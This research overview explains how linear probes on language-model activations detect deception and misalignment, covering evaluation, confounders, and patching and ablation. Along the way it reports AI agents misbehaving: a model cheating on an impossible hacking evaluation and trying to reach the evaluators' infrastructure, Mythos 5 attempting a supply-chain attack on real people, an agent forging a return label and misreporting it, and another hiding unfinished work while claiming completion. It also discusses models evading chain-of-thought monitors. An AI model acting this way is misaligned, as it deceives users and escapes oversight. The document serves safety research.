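# Detecting misalignment from a model's internal activations: reliability as models grow, and use of the signals in training

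## Activations, probes and misalignment: the background

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text through long chains of arithmetic, and whoever runs the model can record the intermediate results, called activations. Activation monitoring means looking for misbehaviour in these results, either instead of reading the model's text or alongside it. Researchers also call it white-box monitoring, whereas black-box monitoring uses only what the model writes and does. The most common white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and scores how strongly a concept, such as deception, is present. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it examines whether these detectors keep working on larger models and in ordinary use, and what happens when developers use their scores to train a model.

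### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer does two things. Its attention part works out, for each token, how much weight to give to every earlier token, and brings over a weighted mix of the information held there. Its feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result:

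vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In most work on probes, it is the residual stream after that layer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a conversation of a thousand tokens produces about 655 million numbers, and very little of this information shows up in the text. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so something computed at layer 20 is still there at layer 60 unless a layer in between has cancelled it, and a researcher can read it at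 any point until then. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one tool for doing this, a single linear map at each layer that reveals intermediate results the model uses in its reasoning.

A single neuron typically contributes to several features of the computation, and to different ones in different contexts (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Because of this, researchers generally can't find a concept by looking up one coordinate, so they look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates.

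### Lying, reward hacking and sycophancy

A model's behaviour is misaligned when the model could have done what its developer or user intended but did something else. Three examples appear often in the literature.

A model lies when its output contradicts what it internally represents as true. If it has the fact wrong, a false answer is only a mistake. The two can be hard to tell apart from the output alone. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of chance. Deliberately choosing the wrong answer every time would have scored zero. The model could have been guessing, or answering half the questions honestly and the rest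 deliberately wrong, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these. Inside the model, the team found that features responding to harm interacted with a refusal feature, and that together they kept the relevant attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature (subtracting its direction from the activations) brought accuracy back to 93%. The model had therefore not lost the ability to answer, though the team's term "withholding" describes the mechanism better than "lying".

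Reward hacking means earning the training reward in a way its designers did not intend. A textbook example is a model that is rewarded when a program passes its tests, and edits the tests instead of fixing the program. Models do similar things outside training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, once ran a hacking evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

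Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. For example, a sycophantic model might answer 15 when asked for a sum, but agree that it is 12 if the user mentions thinking so.

In each of these cases, a bad output can look just like an innocent one. A false statement may be an error, passing tests may reflect a real fix, and the user may be right. The difference lies in how the model produced the output, which makes activations an attractive place to look. However, a probe that fires may have detected only something that tends to accompany misalignment, rather than the misalignment itself.

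### How to make a linear probe

The recipe starts with labelled examples, say some hundreds of honest responses and some hundreds of lies. The researcher runs each through the model and saves the activations at one chosen layer, often taking the last token or an average over the response. A linear probe then gives each activation *z* the score

*w·z + b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w·z* multiplies each weight by the matching coordinate and adds up the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the response. Fitting the probe means searching for the *w* and *b* that best separate the two labels, usually by logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

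Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands, and three lies gave (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5) while three honest responses gave (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The first coordinate exceeds the second by 2 in every lie, and the two are equal in every honest response. The weights *w* = (1, −1) with *b* = −1 therefore give every lie a score of 1 and every honest response a score of −1, so a threshold of 0 separates them perfectly.

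We can also get a direction without fitting, which takes less computation. The average lie is (5, 3) and the average honest response is (2, 2). Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives (3, 1), the difference-of-means direction. To use it as a probe, we can set *b* to −13, so that the point halfway between the averages, (3.5, 2.5), scores zero.

| Activation | Label | Fitted probe: *w* = (1, −1), *b* = −1 | Difference of means: *w* = (3, 1), *b* = −13 |
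|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | lie | 1 | −3 |
| (5, 3) | lie | 1 | 5 |
| (7, 5) | lie | 1 | 13 |
| (0, 0) | honest | −1 | −13 |
| (2, 2) | honest | −1 | −5 |
| (4, 4) | honest | −1 | 3 |

With the same threshold of 0, the difference-of-means probe misses one lie and wrongly flags one honest response. It makes these errors because both coordinates also rise and fall together with something unrelated to lying, such as the formality of the text, and the difference of means doesn't correct for this variation. The fitted probe cancels it by giving the second coordinate a negative weight.

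However, the example makes the fitted probe look better than it would in practice. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and when there are more coordinates than examples, some direction will separate the examples under almost any labelling, even a random one. A perfect score on the examples used for fitting therefore means little, so researchers test probes on held-out data, preferably of a different kind. The difference of means is less prone to fitting chance patterns in the sample. It is also the usual choice for steering, where a researcher adds the direction to the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

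### Measuring how well a detector works

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Suppose a probe gives four lies the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five honest responses the scores 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

| Flag every score above | Lies flagged | True positive rate | Honest responses flagged | False positive rate |
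|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also causes more false alarms. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest response. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The lie scoring 9 ranks above all five honest responses, the lies scoring 7 and 6 each rank above four, and the lie scoring 3 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 15/20 = 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

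Published figures are often far higher. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on two simple datasets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of short role-plays. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or underperformed on purpose in safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

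Even so, the team judged this insufficient as a robust defence. One reason to agree may be the number of false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive and the same error rates held, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not account for how rare deceptive responses are.

### The vocabulary of training

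Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns one vector into the next. Unlike activations, which change with every input, weights change only in training. The developer defines a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output is. For each weight, the gradient of the loss shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this procedure over trillions of tokens of text, with a loss that is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

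Preference learning starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one as better. The developer can adjust the model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, or use the pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is given a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a reward model or from an automatic check such as a set of tests. Because the model has no worked answer to copy, it can find ways to get a high reward that no one foresaw.

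To limit how far a model drifts, developers often subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of the two models differ, and β sets how much that difference costs. Suppose the starting model gave answers A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the current one gives A with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing, the average reward has risen by 0.4. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04 and the change pays. With β at 2 it is 0.74 and the change does not. In this form the penalty compares only the probabilities of outputs. Two models that write identical text can compute it through different activations, so a small divergence does not guarantee that a probe built for the starting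 model still works on the trained one.

### Why developers want to look inside

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers commonly have a second model read it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Mikulik and colleagues called this a unique opportunity for AI safety, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it.

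By the end of 2026 there was good evidence that models were becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report that AISI published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One of the report's measures was how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

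A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), tested the model on 37 benchmarks covering puzzles, code, science and mathematics. It estimated that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning would probably take a human 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is shaky because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assumed a score of zero on them. The raw scores, which do not depend on that assumption, also show improvement, with accuracy on competition mathematics rising from 39% to 77%.

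Part of the trend appears to come with ordinary progress. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can instead increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The team acknowledges that both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models scale.

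Even extensive written reasoning can also mislead. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

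AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. When comparing methods, it helps to name the detector too, because a model could become harder to monitor through its text while probes on its activations work as well as before. The decline of written reasoning is a reason to try probes, but not evidence that they will detect what the text leaves out.

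Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have changed their plans partly in response. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved over the past year from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Anthropic's reasons was the concern that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its text. Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and concluded that improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring had become more urgent.

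## What a probe has detected when it fires

A probe is trained to separate two sets of examples, and it can use any difference between them that does so. If every lie in the training data came with an instruction to lie, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. A high score on a new response means only that its activations resemble those of the examples labelled deceptive, and researchers still have to find out in what way.

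An honest agent and a deceptive one can differ in many respects, as a case from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark gives AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) everyday errands in simulated apps, and an automated judge compares what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one errand, the user wanted to return a cabinet and have the return-label email forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another made up a label, gave the file the original's name, sent it to the friend as if forwarding the email, and told the user that a ready-to-print label was in the friend's inbox. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

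### Five possible targets

A detector that fired on the second agent could be responding to the topic of the text (labels and returns), the situation (a failed tool and a user waiting for a result), the model's belief (that the file is not the real label), its intention (that others should take it for the real one), or its next action (sending the file). These often occur together in training data, so a probe can score well whichever one it detects. But in each pair, one can occur without the other, as shown by these cases, most of which are invented variations on the cabinet errand.

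| Pair | A case in which they come apart |
|---|---|
| Topic and situation | The agent summarises a news story about fraud. The text is about deception, but the agent has nothing to hide. |
| Topic and belief | "The label is real" and "the label is fake" have the same topic, and the agent believes only one of them. |
| Topic and intention | The agent translates a swindler's letter for a court, and wants the court to know exactly what it says. |
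| Topic and action | The agent explains how people forge labels, but does not forge one. |
| Situation and belief | The attachment is unreadable, but the agent misreads the error message and thinks the forward worked. |
| Situation and intention | The user is rehearsing a play, and the agent reads the part of a dishonest clerk. It is not trying to fool anyone. |
| Situation and action | Both agents in the benchmark met the same unreadable file, and only one made a replacement. |
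| Belief and intention | Two agents know that the replacement is home-made. One wants to pass it off as the original, and the other offers it as a stopgap. |
| Belief and action | An agent sends a fake label, in one run knowing that it is fake and in another believing it is real. |
| Intention and action | The agent means to pass off a fake, but reaches its email limit before sending anything. |

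A probe that responds to the situation can still be useful. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built probes to track the situation a prompt describes. Given a prompt stating that Greg is a nurse, they aimed to decode the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from the activations. If the model then calls Greg a physicist, the mismatch is informative. Problems arise when someone mistakes a reading of the situation for a reading of the model's belief, intention or next action.

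### What Apollo's deception probes respond to

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B that are a common starting point. They trained one on true scientific statements, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The honest and dishonest examples therefore differed only in the instruction, so the probe could not have separated them by topic. They trained the other on short role-plays in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive.

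*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that the team trained its probes on instructed deception but tested them on spontaneous deception. The high scores on those tests are evidence that something carried over. But the probes also fired much more on honest responses in deception-related settings than on ordinary chat, and the team acknowledged that they might partly be detecting deception-related text. This matters for the 95–99% detection rate because the team set the threshold on ordinary chat, so part of the gap between deceptive responses and chat may come from the setting.

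Two groups have since tested these probes on cases chosen to distinguish between the things they might be detecting. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, wrote prompts that look deceptive but involve no attempt to deceive. The model answered sarcastically, played a game of "wrong answers only", spoke as a medieval peasant, rehearsed an actor's deceptive line, or translated one. The probes often flagged these responses.

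von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer factual questions in character, for instance as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They first scored each answer after the prompt that had produced it, so that true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a persona prompt. A probe can succeed at this by recognising the persona. They then placed both answers after the same persona prompt, which removes the shortcut. Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

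The table gives the AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama-3.3-70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones more often than not.

| Test | Apollo, instruction data | Apollo, role-play data | von Klinski and colleagues' own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own prompt | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Both answers after the persona prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.976 |
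| The true answer is the less likely one | 0.399 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| The true answer contradicts the persona's private belief | 0.747 | 0.640 | 1.000 |
| The true answer breaks an instruction | 0.170 | 0.393 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on contrasting instructions does worst where obedience and truth conflict, as expected if it partly detects disobedience. The team's own probe did well because its training data included questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer. However, it was built to pass these particular tests, and the team expects many more confounders. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

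Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it agrees with the persona. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user who reads a falsehood is misinformed either way. Someone who thinks the persona's beliefs are temporarily the model's own could regard some of these probe failures as correct readings.

Testing on instructed deception can inflate a detector's results. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed deception from truthful responses, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on uninstructed deception. More than 90% of the deceptive test responses were instructed, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on those. However, several of the uninstructed responses disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as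 the truthful ones, so some of the apparent misses may be due to doubtful labels.

### The belief requirement

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so a lie detector has to be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) showed in *Did you lie?* that existing models trained to deceive often don't meet this requirement, which makes earlier results on them, both good and bad, hard to interpret.

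Suppose training teaches a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, which would make it sincere but wrong, or it might have learned the answer as a reflex that involves no belief about the sky. A post on *Did you lie?* uses this example to illustrate an argument from Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. All three models produce the same sentence, but a good lie detector should fire only on the one that still believes the sky is blue.

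To tell which model we have, Smith and colleagues start from how we explain behaviour in general. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. With a language model, we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are writing more sentences.

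We also can't assume that a model's beliefs stay the same from one prompt to the next. When Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", simply asking it to stop role-playing was enough. They interpret the first case as a real change of belief rather than a lie. In other tests, the models seemed to recognize that the scenario was artificial. Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer when asked who would probably write the prompts in MASK, a well-known honesty benchmark. A model that treats a scenario as fiction may say false things in it without trying to mislead anyone.

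Researchers can instead try to implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. This sometimes works, but less often for implausible claims. To check whether it worked, they have to use the same methods they would use on any other model, so they still face the original problem of determining what a model believes.

These difficulties lead to a circularity when we try to show that a detector catches well-hidden lies. We need a model that hides a belief well, and proof that it holds the belief. If everything the model says and does fits the lie, we have no proof, but if something gives the belief away, we already have a way to detect the lie. People who build test models can therefore use only lies that are detectable in some setting. The post on *Did you lie?* points out that this biases the evaluation towards detectable cases.

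There are partial ways around this. Cooney and colleagues used the written reasoning of 13 new test models to check what they believed, and a later section reports how detectors performed on these models. But labels taken from written reasoning count deception as honesty whenever the reasoning doesn't reveal it, so a detector that recognises only the deception stated in the reasoning would look perfect. Agents provide more evidence because they act as well as speak. In *AgentDecept*, the judge counts a fact as known to the agent only from the turn after a tool returned it. If an agent sees an error message and then reports success, its report contradicts its own record. Even so, Zhang and colleagues label only whether the report misleads, not whether the agent intended it to.

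Some misaligned behaviour involves no lie. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that successful deception probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. A model that sincerely holds a harmful belief has no such conflict. Lie detectors can also miss omissions because, as Anthropic notes, they score only assertions. In one *AgentDecept* task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. It added the songs but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and deceived the user by reporting the additions without mentioning the unfinished removals.

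### Predicting an action before it happens

Predicting actions avoids part of the belief problem, because anyone can check afterwards whether the model did the harmful thing. A monitor would also need to predict actions to stop an agent in time. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested three methods on three models and got three negative results.

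For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (AUROC 1.000), but in two tests it gave no warning of what the model would do. In the first, its score never crossed the threshold at any of the 143 points checked just before the model's turn to respond. The second used prefills, where the researcher writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model go on. The model continued the unsafe answer in 342 cases, and the detector fired on none of them.

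With Llama-3.1-8B, the team fitted probes at the last token of unsafe prefills, just before the model either continued or turned back. Probes identified the prompt's domain from these activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common outcome. For example, if the model continued in 70 of 100 cases, always predicting "continues" would be right 70 times and the probe about 75 times. Training a probe on one domain and applying it to another showed no benefit in five of the six combinations.

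The third test used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. Scores along these directions made sense as descriptions of the text. The team then compared two prompts that began identically. The model's internal states were necessarily indistinguishable until the prompts diverged, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The emotion scores up to that point therefore could not be used to predict which way the scenario would go. The team also steered the model with these directions. The effect on behaviour looked less specific to emotion when compared with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography than it had seemed at first.

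Fomin and colleagues present these results as limited, and three failures do not rule out that activations contain information about future actions. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) suggests that the choice of training examples may be the cause. Its experiments concern prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. Qwen2.5-7B ran 280 office tasks. In 40 there was no attack, in 99 the model encountered an attack but did not obey it, and in 141 it made the unsafe tool call.

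Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, on unsafe cases against everything else. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the tool call, but it had learned to detect attacks, so it also flagged all 99 cases where the model had resisted. Among attacked cases, its AUROC for predicting what the model would do was 0.672. Sinha then trained only on attacked cases, so that the presence of an attack could no longer help. A simple probe of the same type now reached 0.763, and a logistic regression probe reached 0.853.

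So the activations contained information about the coming action. But a classifier that used only the words of the visible prompt reached 0.855, so the probe found nothing in these tasks that was not available from the text. On new attack templates, the logistic probe also fell to 0.572, not far above guessing, while the simpler one held at 0.756. The model's own estimates of how likely it was to comply scored only 0.615. Sinha did not rerun the experiments of Fomin and colleagues, so the choice of training examples is only one possible explanation for their results.

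Predicting whether a model's answer will be unsafe is easier once the model has produced much of the reasoning that leads to it. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, found that a linear probe on the activations of a model's written reasoning can predict whether its final answer will be unsafe.

### Probes for misaligned thinking

Another ICML 2026 paper, *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, reports much more encouraging results. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues broke misalignment down into 18 indicators, which are smaller cognitive processes that occur across different kinds of misbehaviour, and trained a linear probe for each on multi-turn conversations they generated. On benchmarks unlike the training data, covering five misaligned behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, matching a strong language model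 acting as judge. They also raised few false alarms on natural, harmless conversations.

The figures 0.935 and 0.801 come from tests of different abilities, so the gap between them isn't a disagreement about how well probes work. Fomin and colleagues tested whether activations reveal an action before the model has produced any of it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether probes recognise misaligned thinking in a conversation. A probe could recognise such thinking well and still be unable to tell, just before it begins, which of two courses the model would take.

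The indicator study is better evidence on generalisation, because its test material differed from the training material and included ordinary traffic. But harmless conversations usually differ from misalignment benchmarks in topic and situation as well as in behaviour, so the probes may be responding to tempting situations. Ruling that out would require comparing models that behave well with models that behave badly in the same situation, as Sinha did. And since a judge does about as well, the result doesn't show that the probes detect thinking that is missing from the text. The probes could still be worth using because they take little compute.

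Zhang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the indicator study, adapted its method to agents' reports. Their probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. These rates are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs. More importantly, the team applied the probe to the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, rather than to the agents' own activations. The probe therefore detected something another model could work out from the transcript, not a trace of Gemini's private intention.

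### Two standards of reliability

How much of this matters depends on what the probe is for. One standard is that it should be a useful signal among several. Suppose 1% of an agent's reports are deceptive, and a probe flags 60% of these and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 reports, it flags 60 deceptive and 495 honest ones, so a flagged report has about an 11% chance of being deceptive. That is far too low to conclude that the model was deceptive, but it is a good reason to check the flagged reports first. If a second monitor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the probe's, both will flag 36 deceptive reports and about 25 honest ones, so a report flagged by both has a 59% chance of being deceptive.

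Independence matters because two monitors that respond to the same tempting situation will raise many of the same false alarms, and the second will add little. So it helps to know what a probe responds to, even if we only want a useful signal. Error rates on realistic data and a comparison with a text monitor are enough to show that the signal is useful, without settling what the model believes. Smith and colleagues agree that specific, checkable behaviours in current models are a useful target.

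The other standard is a high-confidence claim about what an uncooperative model believes. A developer would need this to conclude from a low score that a capable model is not hiding anything. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish evidence about behaviour, which can justify monitoring and follow-up, from evidence about causes, which a safety case needs if it must hold under distribution shift. Evidence about causes requires interventions like those described in the next section. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* argues that beliefs and intentions may belong to the model as a whole and not to any part of it, so there may be no single internal variable to find.

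In the calculation above, we also assumed we know what share of deceptive reports the probe catches. To measure that share for an uncooperative model, we would need examples of lies it was trying to hide, with proof of what it believed. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers do not yet have such examples.

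## Counterfactual and layerwise diagnostics

Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe detects by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. These experiments are counterfactual because they compare what the model did with what it would have done if one part of its computation had been different. Layerwise diagnostics repeat a measurement or an intervention at every layer to find where a concept is easiest to read or has the most influence. Researchers can also build the counterfactual into the prompt instead of changing the activations, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did in *Would This Change Your Answer?*

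### Encoded and used

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *z* = (2, 1), and a concept's direction is (1, 0), so the first coordinate measures the concept's strength. The rest of the model computes an output *w·z*. We test whether the output depends on the concept by changing the first coordinate from 2 to −2 and recomputing the output.

| Weights *w* | Output for (2, 1) | Output for (−2, 1) | Change |
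|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | 1 | −4 |

A probe along (1, 0) reads 2 before the change and −2 after it, whichever weights come next, so it detects the concept equally well in both models. But the first model gives the same output whatever the concept's value is, and the second does not. Both models express the concept in their activations, and only the second relies on it. (A later section covers attempts to penalise reliance during training.)

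A model's activations may still contain information that it has already used and that no longer affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found an apparent case of this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at an object's position changed the predicted count, although a probe could read the count there only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count at the same positions, but swapping the activations there had little effect. Attention had probably already moved the count to the token from which the model produces its answer.

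In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as "True" or "False". The team split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary (here, 16,384 entries). They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

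Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model kept giving valid answers, so the changes didn't come from breaking it. When the team ranked features on one half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap was smaller: 12.2% for features high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe. The probe-only features still had some influence, but a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features most affect the model's answers.

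### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching requires two runs of the model. Suppose a model labels the statement "Paris is the capital of France" true when prompted to be honest and false when prompted to lie.

1. Run the model on the honest prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the lying prompt and record the answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer and one token, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the honest run.
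4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the answer has changed.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and token gives a map of where the difference between the prompts matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this version denoising. Noising instead copies activations from the lying run into the honest one. The two can give different results. For example, if two attention heads each carry the instruction to be honest, and either is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting only one leaves it honest.

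Ablation removes a direction from an activation *h* by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h′* = *h* − (*h·ŵ*)*ŵ*

where *ŵ* is the direction scaled to length 1. Ablating (1, 0) from (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* instead:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. With *v* = (1, 0) and α = −4, steering turns (2, 1) into (−2, 1), which is the replacement we made earlier.

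| Experiment and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising brings the behaviour back | The patched activation is sufficient for it in this context | Whether the model has other routes to the same behaviour |
| Noising breaks the behaviour | Something in the original activation was necessary | Which part of the activation it was |
| Ablating one direction changes the output | The output is sensitive to that direction | Whether the model needed the concept |
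| Ablating one direction changes nothing | The output is not sensitive to that direction | Whether the model uses a copy of the concept stored elsewhere |
| Steering produces the behaviour | A push of this size in this direction is sufficient | Whether activations ever move that far without help |

Researchers often draw stronger conclusions from ablation than the results support. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) explains why with an activation that stores the same value twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate, and we ablate it to get (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second coordinate just as well. If the rest of the model also uses the first coordinate, the ablation ruins the output even though *h* still contains *y*. If the rest of the model uses the second coordinate instead, the output doesn't change, even though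 it depends entirely on *y*.

Jiang found the same pattern in small models that tracked properties such as whether a string of bits had so far contained an odd number of ones. After the ablation, a new probe fitted at the same layer recovered the original accuracy in every case tested (for example, 0.988 compared with 0.987 before). Jiang then used a more thorough method, which repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting all these directions reduced two pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71% and 89%, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one pretrained model, ablating a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, while the full deletion removed almost all of it.

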